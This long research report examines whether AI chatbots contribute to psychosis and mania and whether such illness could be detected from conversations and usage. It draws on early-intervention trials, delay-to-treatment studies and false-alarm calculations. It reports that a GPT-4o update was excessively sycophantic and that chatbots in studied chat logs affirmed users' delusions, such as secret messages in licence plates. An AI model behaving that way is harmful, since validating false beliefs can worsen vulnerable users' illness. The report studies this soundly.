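Sudden changes to a product offer another way to test for a causal effect. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Where the 185 reports give a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. This timing fits a causal effect, but press coverage was also growing in those months, and the support group began collecting reports in August, when recent events were freshest in memory.

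National health registers could provide a better test, because they record every first episode whether or not a doctor mentioned ChatGPT. Researchers could check whether first episodes rose after such a change in the age groups that use chatbots most, then follow the same birth cohorts for another decade. Those cohorts should end up with more cases in total if chatbots cause new illness, but if chatbots only bring illness forward, the early rise should be followed by a shortfall as the cohorts reach their thirties.

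## What early-intervention programmes have shown

If an assistant persuaded a 20-year-old in a first psychotic episode to see a doctor six months sooner, the benefit would depend on how well treatment works and whether it works better when started earlier. There is fairly good evidence that specialist teams help patients more than ordinary clinics do over the first two years, although most of that advantage is gone a few years later. It is harder to establish whether starting earlier itself helps, because researchers can't randomly assign ill people to wait for treatment.

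### What a team does in the first two years

An early-intervention service is a specialist team that treats people in the first years of a psychotic illness. It combines medication, therapy, work with the family and help with study or jobs, which patients would otherwise have to find separately.

*A randomised multicentre trial of integrated versus standard treatment* (Petersen, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2005) tested OPUS, a two-year Danish programme that later became the model for services across the country. Each staff member looked after about ten patients, compared with 20 to 30 in an ordinary community mental health centre. One team member was responsible for each patient and met them at home, in the office or wherever else they preferred. Someone from the team visited patients in hospital every week. If a patient was reluctant about treatment, the team stayed in touch and kept trying.

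The team also tried to reach at least one relative of every patient. It offered families 18 months of group meetings, in which four to six patients and their relatives worked on everyday problems. Patients who struggled socially could join a smaller group to practise conversation and ways of coping with symptoms.

Patients in ordinary care had access to the same medicines under the same national guidelines, so the trial mainly tested the other parts of the programme. For the student with the licence plates, these might include a meeting with her parents, a plan for what to do if the messages came back, and help asking the university for a later exam date.

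### OPUS, LEO and RAISE

The three best-known trials compared care from a specialist team with usual care. The table gives the specialist team's figure first.

| | OPUS | LEO | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Copenhagen and Aarhus | Lambeth, London | 34 clinics in 21 US states |
| Recruitment | 1998–2000 | 2000–2001 | 2010–2012 |
| Patients | 547, aged 18–45 | 144, aged 16–40 | 404, aged 15–40 |
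| Staying in treatment | No outpatient visits in the second year: 7% v 31% | In regular contact at 18 months: 86% v 68% | Median time in treatment: 23 v 17 months |
| Going into hospital | 59% v 71% in the first year | 33% v 51% over 18 months | 34% v 37% over two years |

After two years, OPUS patients scored 0.32 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale of psychotic symptoms than patients in ordinary care. Petersen and colleagues compare this to one patient in three improving by a full step, such as from moderate to mild. The difference was 0.45 points for negative symptoms, such as lost motivation and withdrawal. OPUS patients also misused alcohol and drugs less, but the programme had no significant effect on depression or suicidal behaviour.

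The interviewers knew which treatment each patient had received, which could have biased their ratings. In addition, 40% of patients in ordinary care and 25% of those in OPUS missed the two-year interview. If all the missing patients had recovered completely, the advantage of OPUS would no longer be statistically significant. But they were probably doing worse than the patients who were interviewed, in which case the advantage would be larger than reported.

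*The Lambeth Early Onset (LEO) Team* (Craig, Garety and colleagues, 2004), a much smaller trial, found that 30% of the specialist team's patients relapsed within 18 months, compared with 48% in ordinary care. But by chance the specialist team had fewer men and more people in a first rather than a second episode, both of which favour a good outcome. After adjustment for these differences and for ethnicity, the gap in relapses was no longer significant. The specialist team's patients still had fewer readmissions and were less likely to drop out. They also spent an average of 6.9 months in work, compared with 4.2 for patients in ordinary care (Gafoor, Nitsch and colleagues, 2010, *Effect of early intervention on 5-year outcome in non-affective psychosis*).

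RAISE dealt with some of these weaknesses. In *Comprehensive Versus Usual Community Care for First-Episode Psychosis*, Kane, Robinson and colleagues (2016) randomly chose 17 of the 34 clinics to offer NAVIGATE, a programme combining carefully managed medication, individual therapy, family education and help with work or study. Interviewers assessed patients by video without knowing which kind of clinic they attended. NAVIGATE patients improved more in quality of life and symptoms than patients in usual care, with effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. More of them also took up work or study.

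Hospital admissions in RAISE did not differ significantly between the programme and comparison clinics. Kane and colleagues had expected a difference, and suggest that the comparison clinics were unusually good because every clinic in the trial had volunteered to provide the new programme.

*Comparison of Early Intervention Services vs Treatment as Usual for Early-Phase Psychosis* (Correll, Galling and colleagues, 2018) pooled these three trials with seven others, covering 2,176 patients. Patients treated by the specialist teams did better than those given usual treatment on all 13 outcomes that the researchers could combine.

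| Outcome by the end of treatment | Specialist team | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped treatment for any reason | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| Went into hospital at least once | 32.3% | 42.4% |
| Relapsed | 19.6% | 29.1% |
| In school or work | 52.5% | 45.3% |

The hospital result is the least secure. Smaller trials tended to report bigger effects, which suggests that some trials with disappointing results were never published. After a correction for this, the estimated reduction in the risk of hospital admission fell from 26% to 13%, and chance alone could explain the smaller figure. In the four trials that recorded how often patients received treatment, the specialist teams also provided about twice as much treatment, so some of the benefit may come from the amount of care rather than from anything special about the teams.

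Specialist teams had a larger advantage in symptoms in trials with younger patients. This could support a youth setting, but Correll and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. Patients across all ten trials averaged 27.5 years old, and the finding comes from comparing eight of those trials by average age. Those eight also differed in many other ways, so the finding doesn't show that a 20-year-old gains more from a specialist team than a 40-year-old would.

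### After the specialist care ends

OPUS patients moved to ordinary care after two years, and their advantage in symptoms had disappeared by the fifth. However, Melau, Jeppesen and colleagues (2011) report in *The effect of five years versus two years of specialised assertive intervention* that OPUS patients remained less likely to be living in institutions. By ten years, most of the differences seen at two years had faded, according to *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity*.

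The longest follow-up, *Clinical Recovery and Long-Term Association of Specialized Early Intervention Services vs Treatment* (2023), found no significant difference between the groups after 20 years in symptoms, daily functioning or recent hospital use. By then, 13.1% of the OPUS group had died, compared with 15.1% of the other group. Only 164 of the original 547 patients took part in the interviews, but the data on deaths and hospital stays come from national registers that cover nearly everyone. About 18% of those assessed had fully recovered, meaning they were both well and functioning well.

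Five-year results from the other two trials are less clear. Gafoor and colleagues traced 99 of the 144 LEO patients and found no difference between the groups in hospital admissions from three and a half to five years after the start, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. In RAISE, so many patients had left by five years that the result depended on what the researchers assumed about them. NAVIGATE showed no significant advantage if the missing patients had fared like similar patients who stayed, but a large one in a model that allowed for people dropping out because of how they were doing.

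The most obvious explanation for the fading is that the care stopped. Two trials tested this by giving some patients three more years with a specialist team. In the Danish trial, OPUS II, these patients were more satisfied and had a better relationship with the staff, but their symptoms were no better than those of patients who had left after two years. Both groups stayed stable. A Montreal trial, which Lutgens, Iyer and colleagues (2015) set out in *A five-year randomized parallel and blinded clinical trial*, had more encouraging results. Over the three extra years, patients who stayed with the specialist team averaged about 92 weeks free of significant psychotic symptoms, compared with 64 weeks for those who moved to regular care.

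The two results may differ because the patients who left specialist care went on to different services. Ordinary Danish services were fairly good by the time of OPUS II, whereas many of the Montreal patients went back to general clinics or family doctors. Longer specialist care probably matters most where the alternative is poor.

Some benefits could also last without appearing in symptom scores. Correll and colleagues describe a ten-year study in Hong Kong in which patients of an early-intervention service had fewer suicides and suicide attempts and held jobs for longer than similar patients from an earlier period, but their psychotic symptoms were no better. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things in Hong Kong may have changed between the two periods.

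A temporary benefit can still be worth a lot at this age, for example if avoiding a relapse at 21 lets someone finish a degree. But the OPUS results do not support the idea that two good years early on permanently change the course of schizophrenia. *Long-term prognosis of schizophrenia in a Danish context* (Hansen and Starzer, 2025) draws the same conclusion from the 20-year data.

### Duration of untreated psychosis

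All these trials compared kinds of care, and both groups in each trial had waited about equally long for it. This wait, called the duration of untreated psychosis, runs from the first clear psychotic symptoms to the start of treatment. An international consensus statement recommends keeping it under three months.

The delay before treatment is usually longer than that, at least in the United States. Half of the RAISE patients had waited more than 74 weeks. The averages were far higher, at 179 weeks in the NAVIGATE group and 211 in the other, because a minority had been ill for many years. In OPUS the median was about a year. *Psychiatric Hospitalization After Enrollment in Coordinated Specialty Care* (Vohs, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7.7 months among 701 patients of newer American programmes.

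These figures are not fully comparable because some studies measure the delay until the first antipsychotic, some until first contact with psychiatric services, and some until entry to a specialist programme, which may come months later. The onset of psychosis is even harder to date, since patients and relatives have to remember when an odd idea became a fixed belief.

People who wait longer for treatment tend to do worse. Oliver Howes and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses in 2021 and found that a longer delay was associated with more severe symptoms later and a lower chance of remission. They estimated that people who had gone untreated for four weeks had symptoms over 20% more severe at follow-up than people untreated for one week. If so, most of the harm would come early, and shortening a delay from twelve months to eleven would achieve very little. In RAISE, the effect of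 NAVIGATE on quality of life was 0.54 standard deviations for patients who had waited less than 74 weeks, but only 0.07 for those who had waited longer.

These findings do not prove that delaying treatment causes worse outcomes. Some people become ill within days, hearing loud voices and visibly terrified, and their families take them to hospital the same week. Others withdraw over two years as a belief becomes fixed, and nobody notices much until they have stopped leaving their room. Slow onset tends to predict a worse outcome however soon treatment begins. A long delay might therefore just be a sign of this slower illness, and the RAISE patients with short delays may have responded better because their illness was more treatable.

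The timing of assessments could also create the link between longer delays and worse outcomes. Suppose two people's working lives deteriorate at the same rate from the day psychosis begins, but one starts treatment after a month and the other after two years. If researchers assess them five years after each began treatment, the second person will have been ill for nearly two years longer and will look worse, even though the delay made no difference. In 2020, Katherine Jonas and colleagues tested this with patients from Suffolk County, New York, whom researchers had followed for 20 years. When they measured time from the start of psychosis instead of the first hospital admission, patients with long and short delays declined in much the same way.

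The newer American data also fit the idea of a slower illness. Vohs and colleagues found that each extra month of delay before treatment was associated with about 1% fewer hospital admissions, the opposite of what we would expect if delay did harm. They suggest that people whose illness develops slowly cause less disruption and so are admitted less often. Correll and colleagues pooled ten trials and found that delay made no significant difference to how well specialist teams worked, but only five of the trials had recorded the delay.

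The delay before treatment probably does some harm of its own. Even if it had no effect on the brain, someone who spends a year convinced that their friends are spying on them can lose those friends, a university place and a tenancy, and treatment won't bring them back. How much the delay changes the illness itself remains uncertain. The best way to find out is to shorten the delay for a whole region and see whether patients there do better.

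### Campaigns to shorten the delay

From 1997 to 2000, a Norwegian project called TIPS advertised the signs of psychosis in newspapers, in cinemas and on radio and television across Rogaland, the county around Stavanger. It also trained teachers and family doctors. Anyone worried about themselves or someone else could phone a detection team, which would assess the person within about a day. The researchers compared Rogaland with parts of Oslo and with Roskilde in Denmark, which offered similar treatment but had no campaign.

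The median delay between the onset of psychosis and treatment was 5 weeks in Rogaland, a Norwegian county with an early-detection programme, and 16 weeks in the comparison areas without one. Patients in Rogaland also had milder symptoms when treatment began. Among the patients whom researchers could still assess ten years later, 31% of those from Rogaland had recovered, compared with 15% of those from the other areas.

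The Rogaland project is the strongest evidence that reaching people sooner helps, but it has a serious weakness: it chose whole regions rather than assigning patients at random, so it can't separate the effect of the campaign from the effect of the place. At ten years, the Rogaland patients did not have fewer psychotic symptoms than those in the comparison regions. More of them counted as recovered mainly because more of them had jobs, and work may have been easier to find there because Stavanger is the centre of Norway's oil industry.

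The evidence is clearer that the campaign shortened the delay. After the advertising stopped, the median delay rose to about 15 weeks, even though the detection team carried on. People seem to have needed regular reminders of what psychosis looks like and whom to call.

In Connecticut, Vinod Srihari and colleagues began a similar campaign called MindMap in the towns around New Haven in 2015. It used social media to reach young people and their families, offered training to people such as teachers and police officers, and made it quicker to get into a specialist clinic. The team reported in 2022 that delays to treatment had shortened there but not at a comparison clinic in Boston. The New Haven clinic's treatment had already done well in a randomised trial, in which 23% of its patients were hospitalised in the first year, compared with 44% in usual care. According to MDedge, Srihari said that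 running MindMap across a whole state would be "very expensive".

Cheaper efforts that relied on family doctors have had mostly disappointing results. Power, Iacoponi and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 46 groups of London practices to usual care or to training in early detection with direct access to an assessment team. The trained doctors referred more patients straight to mental health services, and fewer patients had very long delays, but the overall duration of untreated psychosis did not change. A later trial of training for family doctors in Birmingham did not shorten it either.

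One reason may be that a family doctor rarely gets to use the training. At the rate Jongsma's team found, a doctor with about 1,200 patients aged 18 to 64 would see a first episode roughly once every four years. Much of the delay also happens before the person sees any doctor. The campaigns that worked were aimed directly at young people and families and gave them somewhere to call.

Campaigns can also be hard to judge by the average delay before treatment. A good one may bring in people who have been ill for ten years and would otherwise never have sought treatment. Including these patients raises the average, which can make the campaign look like a failure.

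### Bipolar disorder

Much less of this evidence applies to mania. OPUS enrolled people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, and LEO and RAISE excluded people whose psychosis came from a mood disorder. An Italian trial in the pooled analysis included people with mood disorders, but only 13% of its patients had mania with psychosis.

The best trial of early care for bipolar disorder is Danish. Lars Kessing and colleagues recruited 158 people who were leaving hospital after one of their first three admissions for bipolar disorder. About half went to a specialised mood disorder clinic for two years, where they received medicine and group sessions about recognising and managing the illness. The rest had standard outpatient care. The researchers reported in 2013 that 36% of the clinic's patients had been readmitted, compared with 55% of the others. The clinic's patients were also more satisfied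 and more likely to take a mood stabiliser or an antipsychotic.

Kessing's team later split the results by age, which very few trials in this field have done. The clinic reduced the rate of readmission by about two-thirds among patients aged 18 to 25 and by about one-third among older patients. Young adults might benefit more, but the younger group had only 29 patients, and neither reduction was statistically significant on its own. A company couldn't reasonably base an age limit on these results.

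All these patients had already been in hospital, so their illness was no longer hard to recognise. Most people wait much longer for help. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 9,415 patients by Jessica Dagani and colleagues, the typical gap between the first symptoms of bipolar disorder and treatment for it was about six years.

Much of that gap is unavoidable because a doctor can't diagnose bipolar disorder before the first manic or hypomanic episode. That episode can come more than a decade after the first depression, as in the Lausanne study. The avoidable delay begins with the first manic or hypomanic episode, which the person may never mention to a doctor. If they later seek help for depression, a doctor who doesn't ask about past mania or hypomania may prescribe an antidepressant alone, despite the risk of triggering mania.

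How much harm the delay does is less certain. In Danish registers, patients who started lithium early in the illness responded to it somewhat more often than those who started late. But as with psychosis, the patients who started late may have had a different kind of illness. No region has run a campaign like TIPS for bipolar disorder to test whether the delay itself affects outcomes.

### Why many patients stop treatment

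Reaching a clinic sooner helps little if the person then leaves treatment. A study by Emily Chi and colleagues used American insurance records from 2013 to 2021 to follow 11,889 people aged 15 to 40 who had filled a first antipsychotic prescription after a first episode of psychosis. Only 19.1% had enough medicine to cover at least 80% of the following year, and the average patient had enough for 158 days (described in Psychiatric Times, *Fewer Than 1 in 5 Young Patients With First-Episode Psychosis Adhere to*, 2026).

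The records showed 27,592 people with a first episode of psychosis, of whom fewer than half (11,889) filled a prescription for an antipsychotic. Among those who did, 23.1% of people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 16.9% of people with mood disorders with psychosis kept to it for a year. Overall, only about 8% of people with a first episode both started an antipsychotic and kept to it for a year.

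The situation is somewhat better than that figure suggests. Insurance records include mistaken diagnoses, as Simon's team found when it checked them against medical notes, and people whose psychosis was brief or caused by a drug may have had good reason to stop taking medication. The records also omit medicine that patients received in hospital. When Chi's team also counted antidepressants and mood stabilisers, the share who kept to treatment rose to 32.7%. But filling a prescription doesn't mean taking the pills, as Psychiatric News points out in *Only 19% of People With First-Episode Psychosis Adhere to Prescribed Antipsychotics* (2026).

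Patients who took their medicine as prescribed had 15% fewer visits to emergency departments, but about the same number of psychiatric hospital stays. The second result is surprising because earlier research linked stopping medicine to relapse and readmission. People with the most severe illness may have been more likely both to stay on medicine and to need hospital, which would hide a benefit.

The researchers suggest that young patients may not see how serious the illness is, may be unsure about long-term treatment, and may worry about weight gain, sedation and sexual side effects. Some of these concerns are reasonable. A 22-year-old who has gained ten kilos and feels well again may decide to stop treatment even if they accept that they were ill.

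### What keeps young people in care

The best-supported benefit of specialist teams is probably that they keep more patients in care. *Neglecting the care of people with schizophrenia* cites a Cochrane review in which 7% of patients left specialist services, compared with 15% in usual care. The reviewers had more confidence in this result than in any other.

Each team offered several kinds of care at once, so the trials can't show exactly which part makes the difference, though they do give some useful hints.

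**Families.** OPUS patients whose relative came to the first interview were more likely to attend later ones. Across the pooled trials, specialist teams improved daily functioning significantly only where they offered family therapy, although the difference from the other trials could be due to chance. Many patients live with family well after 18, but the share varies between programmes. In RAISE, where the average age was 23, 71% of patients lived with relatives. In OPUS, where patients were only about three years older, fewer than one in five lived with their parents.

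Starting mental health care is often frightening. For 60% of the LEO patients, it began with a hospital admission, and about 70% of those admissions were involuntary. Someone whose treatment began that way may well avoid the clinic afterwards. TIPS made the start gentler by letting a worried friend phone the team directly, without a referral and before a crisis. OPUS met people at home, and LEO stayed open at weekends. LEO's patients missed 12% of their appointments, compared with 33% in ordinary care.

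There is less evidence on peer workers, who have been mentally ill themselves and support others. In 2018, Sonia Johnson and colleagues reported a trial of 441 people leaving the care of crisis teams in England. Some worked through a recovery plan with a peer worker, while the others received the same plan by post. Within a year, 29% of the first group needed acute care again, compared with 38% of the second. Few participants were in a first episode, but a peer worker may be particularly useful for a young person who thinks nobody else has had such an experience.

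Help with study or work gives people a reason to attend a programme even if they don't agree that they are ill. In a Melbourne trial by Eoin Killackey and colleagues, 146 people aged 15 to 25 with a first episode of psychosis received either ordinary early-intervention care or the same care plus help from an employment specialist. During the six months of extra help, 71% of those with a specialist had a job at some point, compared with 48% of those without. The gap had closed by the one-year follow-up, partly because more of the people in ordinary care had found work by then.

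How staff treat patients may matter as much as the services they offer. *Autonomy Support from Healthcare Professionals Improves Functioning in Early Psychosis* found in the RAISE data that patients whose clinicians supported their choices functioned better. Better functioning could instead lead to more support, since it is easier to leave decisions to someone who is already doing well.

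## Whether the start of an illness can be recognised from conversations and hours of use

The campaigns that shortened the delay before treatment relied on friends, relatives and teachers to notice that someone was becoming ill. An assistant could do the same only if the company could recognise the start of an illness from what a user types and when. Psychiatrists have tried something similar since the mid-1990s, using long interviews with people who had already asked for help, and their results give a rough idea of how hard the task is.

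### What high-risk clinics can predict

*Towards a Standard Psychometric Diagnostic Interview* describes three ways to meet the criteria for the clinical high-risk state. Most people who qualify have milder forms of psychotic symptoms. For example, the student might suspect that the licence plates carry a message but still be able to doubt it. Others have had a brief psychotic episode that cleared up without treatment, usually within a week. The rest have a known vulnerability, such as a parent with a psychotic illness, and have recently begun to cope much worse with work, study or daily life.

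In *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk*, Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues (2023) pooled 130 studies of 9,222 people, with an average age of 20, who met the criteria for clinical high risk. They found that 15% developed psychosis within a year and 25% within three years. Many of those who had not developed psychosis by then continued to have other mental health problems.

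The 25% figure applies only to people who have already gone to a clinic. *The Dark Side of the Moon* (Fusar-Poli, Schultze-Lutter and colleagues, 2015) examined 2,519 people who had gone for an assessment, including those who did not meet the criteria. About 15% developed psychosis within about three years, compared with 0.1% of the general population. Having a reason to go for an assessment was therefore a much stronger sign of risk than the interview result, since meeting the criteria only about doubles a person's estimated risk. According to *Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments* (Oliver, Arribas and colleagues, 2022), these interviews pick out 93% of the people who later become psychotic, but also 42% of those who don't.

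The risk of psychosis was lower among people assessed at clinics that advertised mainly to the general public or took more self-referrals. It would be lower still among people identified by a company that screened all its users. *Development of the PSYCHS* cites an estimate that 1.7% of young people in the general population meet the high-risk criteria. At the US rate found by Simon and colleagues, about 0.26% of people aged 15 to 29 have a first episode of psychosis in any three years. Even if all of them had met the criteria beforehand, only about 15% of those who met the criteria would develop psychosis within three years, and the true share is probably much lower.

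High-risk clinics also miss most of the people they are meant to find. *Can We Detect the Undetected?* (Inns, Gill and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 1,545 patients in South London who had a first episode of psychosis. The local high-risk service, which takes people aged 14 to 35 and promotes itself in places like schools, barbers and betting shops, had accepted only 119 of them (7.7%) beforehand. Some of the others were too old for it, but early symptoms were very similar in the patients it had seen and those it had missed. About 85% of each group had at least one psychotic symptom in their notes well before the episode, and early symptoms had lasted about 18 months on average.

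All these patients had been in contact with mental health services before their first episode. The researchers had to leave out more than two-thirds of first-episode patients because their notes did not go back far enough, and many of those people had presumably never seen a mental health professional before then.

One reason clinicians miss early symptoms is that they often don't ask about them. In *Documentation of Psychosis Risk Screening in Same-Day Adolescent Behavioural Health Consultations*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied an American clinic for teenagers and young adults that had added questions about psychosis to its consultation form. Staff still asked directly in only 14% of consultations. When they did, they recorded a possible sign in one consultation in five, and for three patients this was the first time anyone had raised the concern.

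These findings are a good reason to try building detection into an assistant. Many people have recognisable symptoms for a year or more, and they may describe them to a chatbot but not to a clinician.

### Predicting illness from health records

Within the health system, software can already help find people at risk. In January 2026, Maite Arribas and colleagues published a model that estimates a patient's risk of developing a psychotic or bipolar disorder over six years. They built and tested it on the records of 127,868 people in South London who were receiving mental health care for other conditions, such as depression. During the study, 3,150 of them received one of these diagnoses.

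The model uses 28 predictors, drawn from information such as age, medicines, hospital stays and symptoms that software found in clinicians' notes. The Mental Elf's *Spotting bipolar and psychosis risk earlier using routine clinical records* reports that the model worked about equally well for psychotic and bipolar disorders, and was still effective without those symptoms.

The model's C-index, a measure of accuracy, was 0.80. This means that if one of two patients falls ill before the other, the model gives that patient the higher risk about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. The score does not mean that the model is right about 80% of patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* reports a more practical measure, an estimated three additional early detections for every 100 patients screened. It adds that researchers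 still need to test the model outside South London.

These patients already had an average risk of about 8% over six years, far above the general public's. The model also used medical information that an AI company lacks. P Risk, a tool for British family doctors, uses such information too, including prescriptions, smoking and past consultations for suicidal behaviour. It scored 0.79 in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*.

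Age matters less once a clinician knows a person's symptoms. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* (Bonnett, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 3,739 people who met the high-risk criteria. Each extra year of age raised the odds of psychosis within 12 months by only about 2%. The final model left out age and used unusual thoughts, disorganised speech and how well the person was coping. It scored only 0.68, even with trained interviewers rating the symptoms. Most participants were in their teens or early twenties, so the study can't compare a 20-year-old with a 45-year-old, but it gives no reason to treat the same symptoms as more alarming at 17 than at 24.

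### What OpenAI's 0.07% measures

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of such conversations, consulting clinicians about them and looking for matches in real use. It said this was an initial analysis that might change materially.

OpenAI did not say how many of the flagged users were ill. It acknowledged that a system must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. When a condition is this rare, even a tiny error rate can distort the total. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the reported figure. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated the estimate.

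The estimate also can't show how many people are just becoming ill. If 0.07% applied to a million users aged 15 to 29, OpenAI would flag 700 of them in a week. At Simon's rate, about 17 of the million would begin a first episode of psychosis that week. But people often go untreated for months, so several hundred could be in an untreated first episode at the same time. Most of the 700 could be these people, people who have had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder for years, or people who are not ill. OpenAI published no breakdown by age or by new and existing illness that would help to tell which.

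### Signs of psychosis in language

Much of the research on detecting psychosis from language concerns how people connect their ideas. People at high risk tend to jump further from one idea to the next, use simpler sentences and leave unclear who or what they mean. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a systematic review, reports that software using such features predicted with 79% to 100% accuracy who would develop psychosis.

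The highest accuracy scores may overstate how well an AI assistant could recognise the start of an illness. In 2015, Gillinder Bedi and colleagues reported perfect accuracy in predicting which young people would become psychotic, but they studied only 34 people, five of whom did. With so few cases, some combination of features may separate the groups by luck. The researchers also analysed speech from interviews, which provides much more information than a short request to an assistant.

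Disorganised language may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* followed 66 patients with psychotic disorders for six months. Several language features changed along with disorganised thinking, but no single feature reliably tracked the overall score for symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. Au Yeung and colleagues note that disorganised speech is not prominent in reported cases of AI-associated psychosis. A program that measured only coherence would miss the student with the licence plates if she explained her theory in clear, well-ordered paragraphs.

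A language model can flag messages that express false beliefs. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chat logs from the same 19 people that Moore and colleagues studied. The model labelled a message as delusional if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and was not joking or telling a story. It caught 80% of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, and 67% of its flags on user messages matched the majority judgement. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a delusion.

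The program would do far worse on ordinary conversations, where delusional messages are much rarer than in these logs. About 15% of the users' messages in the logs were labelled delusional. If the messages that the raters checked were typical of the logs, the program wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless messages. If only one message in 10,000 were delusional, similar to the share in OpenAI's estimate, the same error rate would produce about 700 false flags for each correct one. The program would presumably make fewer mistakes on recipes and computer code, but its error rate would have to be enormously lower for its flags to be useful.

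The program was somewhat more accurate on the chatbots' messages, catching 82% of the delusional ones, with 75% of its flags correct. This suggests it is more promising for checking assistants than for checking users. If an assistant has agreed three times that licence plates carry secret messages, something has gone wrong whether or not the user is ill, and the company can correct the assistant without judging anyone's health. Mehta and colleagues also found that after a chatbot sent one delusional message, it tended to send more, so one such reply is a good reason to check the next few. Moore and colleagues have released their labelling tool, which other researchers could use to test this approach on a wider range of conversations.

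### False alarms at different ages

Suppose a company had a much better detector that, over a year, caught 90% of people having a first episode of psychosis and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. The table applies these assumed figures to a million users in each age group, using the yearly US rates given earlier.

| | Ages 15–29 | Ages 30–59 |
|---|---|---|
| First episodes in a year | 860 | 460 |
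| Correctly flagged | 774 | 414 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,991 | 9,995 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.2% | 4.0% |

Even with this detector, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition, would be about 7% in the younger group and 4% in the older group.

Knowing a user's age helps a little. If a company had equal numbers of users in the two groups and didn't know who was in which, each alarm would have a 5.6% chance of being correct. Knowing that the flagged user was under 30 would raise that chance to 7.2%, and knowing that they were older would lower it to 4.0%. Halving the rate of false alarms would help more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of the older group instead of 1%, 7.6% of its alarms in that group would be correct, slightly more than in the younger group at the original error rate. For half of the alarms to be correct at ages 15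 to 29, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 1,300.

The assumed error rate is also generous because it covers a whole year. A detector that ran every week and wrongly flagged a random 1% of healthy users each time would flag about 41% of them at least once over a year.

Some false alarms would still be useful, because they would involve people who already had a psychotic illness or were in some other kind of trouble and might welcome help. Simon's rates also leave out mania without psychosis, so a detector also designed to detect it would have more real cases to find. But most alarms would still involve people who were not at the start of either illness.

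### Heavy use as a warning sign

Hours of use are much easier to measure than delusions. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT use relates to emotional wellbeing. The first was a randomised trial in which 981 adults typed or spoke to ChatGPT about assigned kinds of topic over 28 days. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend on it more emotionally. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the extra use. They averaged only about five minutes a day, which most people would not consider heavy use.

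The second study used software to look for emotional language in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. It defined heavy users as people who ranked among the 1,000 most active users of ChatGPT's voice feature on at least one day. A small group of users accounted for most of the signs of emotional attachment, and even among heavy users, most showed few signs. Neither study measured psychosis or mania.

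In a survey by Buck and Maheux, 22% of people with high psychosis-risk scores used generative AI several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. Among a million users aged 15 to 29, about 860 would have a first episode in a given year. If they used AI as often as the high scorers, flagging everyone who used it several times a day would identify about 190 of them, along with about 100,000 people who did not have a first episode that year. A flagged user would have about a 0.2% chance of a first episode that year, compared with 0.09% for the age group as a whole.

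A higher threshold might work better, since the 19 people in the chat-log studies had exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages with their chatbots. But nobody has compared them with healthy people who use chatbots as much, such as programmers who keep an assistant open all day.

### Changes in hours, sleep and subject

Two students might each spend four hours a day with an assistant. One has done so all year while writing software. The other used it for 20 minutes each afternoon until two weeks ago, but now uses it through the night and talks about licence plates instead of chemistry. The second student is much more worrying, even though their daily hours are the same.

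Research on sleep supports this emphasis on change. *Utility of Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices for Inferring Physical and Mental Health Outcomes*, a review of studies in people with severe mental illness, found no evidence that total sleep was linked to symptom severity, but several of the studies did find a link with changes or irregularities in a person's own sleep. Total sleep may still matter for mania, since another review, *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, includes a study in which people slept less on days when they had more manic symptoms.

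Some changes appear before an episode. In one study in that review, sleep became more irregular within the night about three days before hypomania. *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* describes another study, in which wrist sensors detected a change from people's usual activity about 16 days before hypomania.

Lim and colleagues made the most accurate predictions, using sleep data from 111 patients to predict whether a patient would be in a mood episode the next day. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.98 for mania and 0.80 for depression. The most useful sign was a shift in the patient's daily rhythm, which tended to move earlier before mania. A company that looked only for late nights could therefore miss someone who had begun waking at four in the morning full of energy.

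Patients often under-report their symptoms as they become manic, so a measure that doesn't depend on their judgement could be useful. *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* followed 178 patients for up to two years and analysed the 43 who had at least one period of hypomanic symptoms. Sleep and activity data detected these periods with a score of 0.91, about as well as the patients' daily reports.

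All of these people already had a diagnosis, so the researchers knew which illness to look for and could expect some episodes. The researchers also had continuous data from a wrist sensor. *Agreement between smartphone-based mobile sensing and actigraphy sleep metrics in young people* found that phone data gave a reasonable estimate of sleep in young people with bipolar disorder, but an AI company sees only what happens in its own product. A message at three in the morning shows that the user is awake, but eight hours without a message might mean that the user is asleep, at work or using another app. The company's sleep estimates would be best for people who use the assistant constantly.

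Several changes together could be much more informative than any one alone. Suppose that a sudden rise in hours, a loss of sleep and a turn towards strange subjects were each ten times as common in people starting a first episode as in others. If the three were unrelated in everyone else, seeing all of them would multiply the odds of a first episode by 1,000. A 20-year-old's chance of a first episode that year would rise from about 0.09% to about 46%.

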